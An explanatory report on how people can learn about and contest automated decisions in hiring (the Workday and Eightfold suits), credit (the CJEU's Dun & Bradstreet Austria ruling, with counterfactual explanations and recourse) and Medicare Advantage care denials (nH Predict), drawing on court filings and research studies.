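Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if that is right, it does not settle a disparate impact claim, because information about an applicant's experience can also reflect a protected trait. A two-year gap in a résumé, for example, may be the result of cancer treatment.

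In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The filings show how the defence can benefit when applicants don't know whether an algorithm screened them. To belong to the age collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI. Workday says there is no evidence that this happened to the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It may be right, since each employer decides which features to switch on. But the applicants could hardly have collected that evidence themselves, because neither a rejection nor silence reveals whether there was a score. Robodebt recipients at least knew that they needed payslips, whereas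 these applicants need a record that only Workday or the employer could have kept.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to infer bias from any single rejection. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that Workday's recruiting platform received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. Regardless of how the software screened them, about 12 in 13 applications therefore ended without an offer.

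For the same reason, the comparison can't show that the features are harmless. If a feature cut older applicants' chances of an interview from 10 percent to 6 percent, nearly all of those applicants would still report rejection or silence. A better test would compare how often each age group advanced with the feature on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data produced in the case do not include it.

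### The impact ratio

Bias audits usually make this kind of comparison with an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 30 of 100 applicants in group A advance and 50 of 100 in group B do, group A's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. By custom, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Group A would reach 0.8 if 40 of its applicants advanced.

The same ratio can come from a large or small number of applicants. If 3 of 10 applicants advance in one group and 5 of 10 in the other, the ratio is also 0.6, but one more success in the first group would raise it to 0.8. Combining results across jobs or employers can also hide a problem, as in this invented example of two employers using the same tool.

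| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Second employer | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 |

The vendor could truthfully report a ratio of 0.9, but that would not help applicants from group A at the first employer. Sellers cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out people from particular groups.

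A rejected applicant can learn very little from even a perfect ratio. Software that advanced a random half of each group would score 1.0 and reject half of the qualified people. She can't learn from the audit whether she was qualified, whether the software misread her résumé, or even whether it scored her. Auditing the tool may protect future applicants, but she can't use the audit to get a recruiter to review her application.

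New York City's Local Law 144 relies heavily on this check. It requires a bias audit of covered hiring tools and a notice to candidates. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the city's rules do not oblige the employer to provide one. The law carries penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills reports that the state comptroller found fault with its enforcement in a December 2025 audit. A law like this is hard to enforce through complaints because an applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or does not use a covered tool.

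### The right to see a score: Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in January 2026. Kistler had applied for hundreds of jobs and felt that "an unseen force" was keeping employers from considering her fairly, HR Brew (2026) reports. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold gathers information from the applicant, the employer and online sources, then scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". The alleged sources include social media profiles, location data and device activity. Employers typically review only high-scoring applicants, according to the complaint. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labels applicants "team player" or "introvert".

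The two women are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people check and dispute their credit files, and do not claim discrimination. The law firm Holland & Hart describes their suit as being about process and transparency, and Mobley's as being about outcomes. The Act's definition of a "consumer report" covers a person's character, reputation and way of life as well as debts, and includes reports for employers as well as lenders. Companies that compile such reports must make certain disclosures and let people review and correct them. According to a Senate report from the time, quoted in the complaint, someone who does not know he lost a job because of a report cannot "tell his side of the story".

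The suit depends on whether Eightfold "assembles or evaluates" information in the legal sense. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, interpreted the law to mean that a company selling scores to employers could meet that test if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, or collected data to train its algorithm. It is less clear whether the law would cover a tool that only compares a résumé with a job posting, though such a tool can also make mistakes. By April 2026 the case was on a federal court docket in California, and the allegations remain unproven.

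One advantage of this route is that applicants would not need statistics about a whole group to show that they never received a notice. The remedy is limited, though. An applicant could correct a profile that confused her with someone of the same name or left out her last job. But if every fact were right and the software still gave her 2 out of 5, she would learn her score and have no obvious way to dispute it.

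### What job seekers choose

The laws and lawsuits offer different protections, and applicants may not value them equally. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 US job seekers recruited through the survey platform Prolific. About three-quarters said an employer had already used AI to evaluate them.

The method was a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages of features that vary at random. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one they would rather be judged by. The descriptions varied in six ways:

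- who decides: AI alone, a person choosing among those the AI lets through, or a person to whom the AI makes suggestions
- how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: about 10, 20 or 30 percent
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out)
- whether a person will look again after a rejection (the appeal)
- whether there is an independent bias audit

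Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that a respondent chose a system. For example, respondents chose systems with an appeal 57.9 percent of the time and systems without one 42.3 percent of the time, a difference of 15.6 percentage points.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points | Change in that effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10 to 30 percent |
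|---|---|---|
| A person decides (either version) | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent was worth 28.5 points, about the same as having a person decide. The audit at the core of New York's law was worth the least, less than half as much as an appeal.

The last column shows that respondents valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10 percent as when it was 30 percent. If people valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. Among 100 qualified applicants, the system would wrongly reject 10 people at the lower rate and 30 at the higher, so an appeal that reversed half of these rejections would help 5 people in the first case and 15 in the second. The researchers had decided in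 advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the changes for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all stayed within that limit, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. So did the change for explanation, which they analysed separately.

The result for human involvement is harder to interpret. The value of human involvement was 28.5 points at a 10 percent error rate, 28.9 at 20 percent and 23.9 at 30 percent. If its value came from correcting errors, it should have risen with the error rate. It fell at 30 percent instead, but the fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a different standard model.

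Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them as people with some standing. They acknowledge that respondents might instead have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The descriptions left out how well the appeal worked, how long it took and how much effort it required.

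The task may also have encouraged shortcuts. The average payment and hourly rate imply that people spent about five minutes on the whole survey, including eight comparisons of six features each. Somebody working at that speed may favour the system with more good features without considering how they combine. Respondents did pay attention, since 92 percent could say afterwards that the error rate had varied, and their choices closely followed it. But the experiment is better evidence that job seekers want an appeal than of why they want it.

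Respondents liked a system in which AI screens applicants first and a person decides among the rest (25.7 points) almost as much as one in which AI only makes suggestions (28.7 points). In the first system, nobody looks at the applications that the AI screens out. A notice to applicants that "a person makes the final decision" would be accurate, but it would probably reassure many people whom the software was about to reject.

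Employers can't treat a steady flow of applications as approval of their use of AI. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers using AI at 3.24, but their belief that those employers had a right to make decisions with it at 2.85.

### What the applicant could see

An honest notice would have to state whether a person looks at low-scoring applications. It should also name the feature the employer has switched on and appear before someone applies, while an opt-out is still useful.

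After an applicant uploads a résumé, the form could show her what the software extracted from it and anything it added from elsewhere. She could then add a missing job or correct a wrong date before the software scored her. This would give her much of what Kistler and Bhaumik are asking for, while a correction could still change the result.

The rejection notice could tell the applicant whether software scored the application, whether a person opened it, and which listed requirement, if any, she did not meet. It could also include a link to request another review. European data protection law gives people a qualified right to human intervention in solely automated decisions, as well as rights to an explanation, but most American applicants depend on what the employer chooses to offer.

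Employers and vendors have a reason not to tell applicants that software scored them, since the message could become evidence in a lawsuit. Claims Journal reports little litigation so far, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. The legal risk of voluntary disclosure is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. A record of which features ran on each application would also help an innocent vendor, because it could quickly show whether the 15,000 people in the Mobley case were scored.

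### The problem of volume

The employers' main objection is that they receive too many applications to treat each one this way. A person spending two minutes on each of the 356 million applications from 2024 would need nearly 12 million hours.

The burden looks more manageable when spread across employers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the applications were divided equally, each organisation would have about 31,000. Reading them at two minutes each would take roughly 1,000 hours, a little over half of one employee's working year. This average is rough because some of those organisations may not use the recruiting product, and a large retailer will receive far more applications than a small firm. Two minutes also allows only a brief review, and a tired recruiter can be as unfair as a program.

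Reviewing only applications from people who object would take less time. If 5 percent of 31,000 applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need about 260 hours a year. More people might ask if it took a single click, though in health insurance few people appeal even when they have much more at stake. An employer could limit the time by reviewing only when applicants say what the software got wrong.

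Some of the other measures need no extra reading. The software already records whether it produced a score and whether a recruiter opened the file, so adding two lines with this information to the rejection email would cost little per applicant. Employers could also have recruiters read a few hundred randomly chosen rejections a year, with the scores hidden. If recruiters found 20 people in 200 they would have liked to interview, the employer would learn something about its tool that an impact ratio can't show, and it could still call those 20 people.

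## Refused credit in Europe: what an explanation lets a person do

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She had a legal right to an explanation, whereas most American job applicants depend on the employer's goodwill to learn whether software scored them. Litigation over what her right covered lasted more than five years, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which identifies her only as CK.

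CK is the decision subject and the phone operator is the deployer. The operator relied on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. When CK complained, the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind the decision. The company had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more.

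In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found this explanation inadequate. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had met its obligations, even though it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She took the city to court, and the Vienna court noticed that the score the company had shown her indicated very good credit, while its actual profile of her had led to the refusal. The company had apparently explained a different result from the one used to deny her the contract.

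### What the company must explain

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

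The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, set a different standard. A person in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

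The word "actually" means that if the company's real profile of CK differed from the one it showed her, the company has to explain how it arrived at the real one.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret is therefore incompatible with EU law. CK gains an independent check on the company's claim to secrecy. But she may have to take an official's word that the explanation is true, and the official needs enough expertise to judge whether it is.

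The judgment builds on SCHUFA (C-634/21), a 2023 case about a German credit agency. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in SCHUFA that scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes or ends a contract. The relevant rights apply to automated decisions, so without this ruling the phone operator's credit agency could have argued that it only supplied a number and that the operator made the decision, while the operator could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

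The Court paused CK's case until it had decided SCHUFA, then asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court did, because SCHUFA had not settled what a company must disclose. The 2025 judgment did not end the dispute, because the national court still has to decide the case itself (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

### The law in late 2026

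CK's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In the wording that the Court quoted, two articles matter most:

- Article 15 lets a person obtain the data that an organisation holds about her. If it makes automated decisions, she can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her.
- Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which she has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, she can still ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions has to contain its own safeguards.

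Because these protections cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, they may not apply if an employee genuinely weighs a score alongside other information. The SCHUFA ruling does make it harder for companies to avoid them through a token human review.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to assess people's credit, to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before using a high-risk system. They have to identify who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm those people, and what they will do if it does. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended this article so that a deployer that has already met some of these requirements in a data protection impact assessment may refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire, including an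 automated tool. These changes reduce duplicated work but make it easier to complete an assessment without speaking to anyone the system affects.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer must explain the role of a high-risk system in the decision and the decision's main elements. This could help where a person makes the final decision, because the deployer would have to explain how the system contributed.

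Refused customers can't yet rely on much of this. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems under Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 27, will apply from 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of the uses affected, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter, and Agent Liability EU's guide, which predates the amendment, says it applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems have been postponed. For now, somebody in CK's position would be wise to rely on the GDPR.

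### The cheapest way to a different answer

The Court suggested telling CK how different data would have changed the result, which is called a *counterfactual explanation*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been 5,000 dollars higher. Software can find such explanations by changing a person's data a little at a time until the decision changes, so nobody has to understand how the model works internally.

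Suppose a lender approves an application when

2 × income − 3 × open debts + years at address ≥ 5

with income in tens of thousands of euros. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has two open debts and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 3, so the lender refuses her. Any of three changes would be enough.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Clear one debt | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 3 = 6 |
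| Earn 10,000 euros more | 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Stay at the address for two more years | 2 × 3 − 3 × 2 + 5 = 5 |

All three make true counterfactual explanations. To give her *recourse*, the lender also has to consider what she can do and how hard it would be. If *x* is her data, *a* a change to the data, and *f* the lender's rule, the task is to

minimise cost(*a*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve, with *a* in the allowed set.

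Here *x* is (3, 2, 3), and clearing one debt is the change (0, −1, 0). The allowed set leaves out impossible changes, such as becoming younger or having fewer than zero debts. The cost is harder to specify because it depends on facts that the lender may not have. If her smaller debt is 1,000 euros, she might clear it in four months, much sooner than she could get a large pay rise. If each debt is 20,000 euros, clearing one might take her five years, and staying where she is for two years would be quicker. The lender would have the same data in both cases, but the best advice would differ. Huang and Grote conclude that no single measure of cost suits everyone.

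Software that looks for the smallest numerical change that would get an applicant approved can easily give bad advice, because the answer depends on the units. If income is measured in tens of thousands of euros, a rise of 10,000 euros counts as a change of 1, so the software would suggest that over waiting two years, which counts as 2. Measuring income in thousands makes the same rise a change of 10, and the software would suggest waiting instead.

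Changing one thing can also affect another. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and others that criticises counterfactual explanations for ignoring these connections. Suppose the applicant follows the lender's advice to earn 10,000 euros more, but the better-paid job is in another town. She moves, her years at the address drop to zero, and her score falls to 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 + 0 = 2, which leaves her further from approval than before.

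The lender might also change its rule while she is waiting. A useful letter would offer several options, mention side effects such as the one from moving house, and state how long the lender will honour the advice.

### When no permitted change works

A second applicant also scores 3. She lives on a fixed disability pension of 15,000 euros a year, has no debts, and has just moved into temporary housing that she must leave within a year. Her score is 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0 + 0 = 3. Only more time at the address can raise her score, and only to 4, so no permitted change will get her a loan.

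The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had earned 25,000 euros. This explanation seems to meet the standard the Court suggested, and it might help her understand the decision, but she can do nothing with it.

With a rule like this one, the lender can find such people before it refuses anyone, by adding up the best values a person could reach on each item and checking whether the total is at least 5. In 2019, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a method for doing this kind of check on linear scoring rules, which add up weighted items as this one does. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2024), by Avni Kothari and colleagues, extended the idea to other kinds of model. The paper's term for a result that a person cannot change is a "fixed prediction".

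An accuracy figure does not reveal these cases. A lender could refuse the same number of people and make the same number of mistakes under two rules, yet one rule could leave far more of the refused applicants with no realistic way to qualify. An evaluation should therefore report how many are in this position. The lender could then look for evidence that its rule ignores. For example, the second applicant may be a good risk despite her score if she has paid her rent on time for ten years.

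### A debt that isn't hers

Suppose instead one of the first applicant's two debts belongs to someone else with the same name. Her true data are (3, 1, 3), which give a score of 6, so the lender should have approved her under its own rule.

All the advice in the table is now wrong for her. Clearing the debt would mean paying a stranger's bill, and the other options would make her work or wait to make up for someone else's mistake. She needs proof that the debt is not hers and a person who will correct the record and reassess her application. She therefore needs contestability, because recourse assumes that the decision was right.

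A counterfactual explanation could reveal the error by luck. If the lender wrote, "We would have approved you with one open debt," she would reply that she has only one. But if the letter said that she needed to earn 10,000 euros more, she would probably accept the refusal and never learn about the second debt. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They point out that asking the applicant whether her record is correct would be much easier.

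The Court of Justice said that the right to check one's data comes from the general right of access in Article 15, not from the right to have the logic explained. A person therefore needs to ask for both the data and the explanation, and a lender that wants to be helpful should send both without being asked. In Robodebt, by contrast, the department sent people letters asking them to confirm figures without showing what it would do with them.

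### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

The Court said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people exercise their right to contest a decision. Two papers from 2026 question whether counterfactual explanations can do that.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is *epistemically* incorrect if a perfect estimate from the same kind of data would have put her chance of repayment above the lender's threshold. Because no estimate can predict every applicant's future, a lender can make a reasonable one and still refuse somebody who would have repaid.

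They argue that the usual explanations do not prove either kind of mistake. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned 200 euros more a year. She might object that she and someone who earns that much are so similar that they should get the same answer. Even if she is right, this shows only that the lender made a mistake about one of them, and the mistake could have been approving the other person. Sometimes neither decision is a mistake, as when a lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

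The same problem affects other popular methods. LIME, for example, estimates how each item of data affects a model's output for people similar to the applicant. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which seems absurd. This would suggest the model is inaccurate for some people like her, but most models are inaccurate in some cases, and the decision about her could still be correct.

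Freiesleben and his co-authors propose three kinds of evidence that they think justify reversing a decision.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. A developer makes many arbitrary choices when training a model, such as the random numbers used to start the process, and other choices could produce a model that performs just as well overall but treats some people differently. Suppose a lender trained 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data are accurate. That is a good reason for a person to look at her application, but it seems a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, since most of the models would also refuse her.

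An applicant has a much stronger case when the lender's data are wrong. If she can prove that a debt is not hers, and the lender's model would approve her without it, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its model. To find out whether an error changed the decision, she would need to see the data and test the model with corrected values.

An applicant may also have evidence that the model never considered, such as the second applicant's ten years of rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues show that giving a perfect predictor more information does not lead it to make more mistakes on average. But lenders have neither perfect predictors nor a model for every document an applicant might send. An employee would have to judge whether the rent record outweighed the low score, and different employees might disagree.

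Huang and Grote accept a lower standard of proof. They count information as useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to require a review. By this standard, some counterfactual explanations give strong grounds for contesting a decision. In their example, an employer rejects a job applicant called Kenji but would have hired him if he had had another year of experience, or if he had been white. He should be able to contest the decision because he would have been hired if he were white, even though an extra year of experience looks like the smaller change.

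This example shows how the two purposes of an explanation conflict. Advice about recourse should cover only things that a person can change, but evidence of discrimination often concerns traits such as age, race or sex, which she can't change. A lender that tries to make its letters more helpful by removing every unchangeable item also removes the evidence that people would need for a discrimination complaint.

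A lender could also choose explanations that suit its own interests, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, cited by Huang and Grote, call "explanation hacking". Sending every relevant counterfactual would prevent this, but there can be too many to send. A model might treat a woman and a Black man like everybody else and still disadvantage Black women, so somebody would also have to check combinations of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test.

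Huang and Grote would instead let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. An applicant who suspected that her address counted against her could enter another one and see whether the result changed. Many people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also recommend a case worker who understands the system and has seen other complaints. They admit that this costs money, and that too many queries could expose other people's data or let someone reconstruct the model.

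The two papers differ on how much evidence a person needs, but both conclude that a single counterfactual explanation is not enough. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest, and that the law arguably entitles people to test the model with other data and to learn how uncertain its prediction was. The Court of Justice has said only that a counterfactual might be a sufficiently clear explanation, so a national court could still require more when a person needs it to make her case.

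CK needed to know something simpler, namely what the company had actually told the phone operator about her. A counterfactual based on the score she had received would have been useless, however well written.

### What affected people ask

Researchers in Vienna have asked people what they would want to know about an algorithm that Austria's public employment service planned but never put into regular use. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. The system compared a job-seeker with a "standard group" of young men with secondary education. It added or subtracted points for differences in age, sex, citizenship, education, health, work history and the local job market. Caring for relatives counted only for women. One model predicted whether the person would work at least 90 days in the next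 seven months, and a second predicted whether they would work at least 180 days in the next two years.

The employment service used these predictions to sort people into three groups. Those with a high chance of finding work would get less help because they probably didn't need it. The middle group would get the usual training and coaching, and those with a low chance would be referred to another facility. A counsellor could move someone to a different group but had to give a reason, much as a supervisor in Allegheny County has to approve closing a high-risk report. The service put the system on hold in 2021 after legal objections over privacy.

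Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI. Half considered this algorithm, and half a wristband that detects when an older person falls. The researchers asked them to imagine voting on whether to adopt the system and gave them 30 minutes to ask questions first. For the second half of that time, they also had a list of questions compiled by AI specialists.

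The people considering the employment algorithm asked 28 questions about which personal characteristics it used and why. They also asked why the employment service wanted the algorithm, how it would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers, and how someone could correct a mistake. One job-seeker said they would want to see the results of any analysis, then asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" The specialists' list had no questions about a system's purpose or its effects on relationships. Five people voted for the algorithm, six voted against it and one did not vote. Eleven voted for the wristband and one voted against it.

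Only six of the twelve people in the employment group were current or former job-seekers; the other six were counsellors. The group was also judging a proposal, and its members had not just received a bad decision about themselves. CK might have cared less about the company's general intentions and more about her own file. Even so, a counterfactual explanation cannot answer several of the group's questions.

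For *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people who had used online services such as credit card approval and insurance. Eight said they would change their answers repeatedly to see whether the decision improved. Huang and Grote recommend similar testing, which people already do where the website lets them. Eight also compared themselves with friends and wondered why they had received different decisions. Six said they had eventually needed to contact a person because the automated service did not explain its special rules.

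The form of an explanation also affects how well people understand it. In the 2023 study, Schmude and his colleagues explained the employment algorithm to three groups of ten people, one through a text, one in conversation and one with an interactive chart. All three groups received the same information, but the people who read the text had the most trouble understanding it. One of them, a car mechanic, said he found it easier when somebody explained things and he could keep asking until he understood. The groups were small and differed in education, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a company that answers an access request with a few paragraphs of text is probably choosing the format that works worst.

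People can also become more confident without understanding more. In the 2024 study, nine people became more confident about their vote after asking questions, whether or not they thought they understood the system better. A company that surveys customers about its explanations could get good results from letters that don't help them. It would learn more by putting an error in a fictional applicant's file and checking whether people who read the letter could find the error and knew how to report it.

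### Would people game the rule?

Lenders worry that applicants who know how a rule works will manipulate their data to satisfy it. Huang and Grote take this concern seriously and add that privileged people can usually manipulate theirs more easily, which could worsen existing inequalities.

Many of the changes people make are not gaming. An applicant who clears a debt is probably more likely to repay a new loan, so the lender should be glad that she followed the advice. But she could also take out one large loan to pay off both existing debts. She would then have one open debt instead of two, and her score would rise from 3 to 6, although she would owe as much as before.

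This trick works because the number of debts is a poor proxy for how much somebody owes. The lender could close the loophole by using the total amount instead. Keeping the rule secret would be less effective, since people with a financial adviser may already know that combining debts helps. Secrecy would then mostly disadvantage applicants who have nobody to tell them.

However, no lender can repair every proxy, and some forms of disclosure do create a risk. If a website showed the exact score for any data an applicant entered, four queries would reveal all three weights in the example. She would enter her real data, then change income, debts and years by one unit each, one at a time. Showing only "approve" or "refuse" and limiting the number of attempts would slow this down, though applicants could still share their results. The objection to disclosure is stronger for fraud detection systems,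 because a dishonest person who knows what triggers a check can avoid it and still commit fraud.

None of this justifies hiding people's own records from them. A lender can tell an applicant that her file contains two debts, name the companies that reported them and give her a way to dispute each one. She would learn almost nothing about manipulating the score, and if one of the debts was not hers, she could get the decision changed without waiting two years or finding a better job.

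## Denied care in Medicare Advantage: appeals that few people file

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract to the government. Nearly all of these members need the insurer's approval in advance, called *prior authorisation*, for some kinds of care. Insurers use it to check that a treatment is medically necessary and to limit their costs.

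When a patient is recovering from a serious illness or injury, her insurer may refuse to approve her admission to a rehabilitation or nursing facility, or it may stop paying while she is still there. The best public figures cover refused admissions, but the best-known algorithm has more to do with decisions to stop paying.

### A forecast of when a patient will leave

The algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how patients will recover in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how naviHealth uses it:

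1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay.
2. nH Predict draws on past patients to estimate how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need afterwards.
3. The coordinator uses the forecast to plan her discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether she still needs the facility.
4. At each review, the coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, who is a doctor.
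5. If the medical director decides against her, she gets a notice that her coverage is ending. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

In Allegheny County, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a family rated high-risk. At naviHealth, only a doctor can refuse care, so the extra step protects the patient. UnitedHealth says its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the nH Predict algorithm.

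Even if that is right, the forecast could still affect the result by influencing when reviews happen. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the software predicts a stay of 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the coordinator schedules their reviews to match, a doctor could end the first patient's coverage a week before anyone considers ending the second's. Coordinators can choose other dates, so the size of this effect depends on how often they do.

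The forecast is based on when similar patients left, which may not be when they were well enough to leave. If insurers cut many of those earlier stays short, the data would make short stays look normal.

### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and was having physical therapy in early July. His insurer then denied further coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that appeals were filed on his behalf and that the insurer did not cover his later care. Lokken has since died. His estate and other plaintiffs have been suing since November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined employees who departed from the tool's forecasts. The company denies this.

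A US Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents in its investigation of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and its majority staff published a report in October 2024. All three companies insisted that people made every final denial, but the investigators found ways employees may have felt pressured to follow a machine's recommendation, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026). *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (Axios, 2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose every year as it automated the process.

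The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the Senate report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the algorithm caused the rise, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. UnitedHealth also says it has never used nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals, which the Senate investigation covered too.

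The lawsuit may not settle whether the patients needed more care, either. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore consider who or what made those decisions.

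In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, which should help establish how much discretion they had. It does not have to reveal the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. In May, the court set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking it to certify a class, and a trial-ready date of December 2027. In September, it moved one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

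### Eight in ten appeals succeed

The most recent figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

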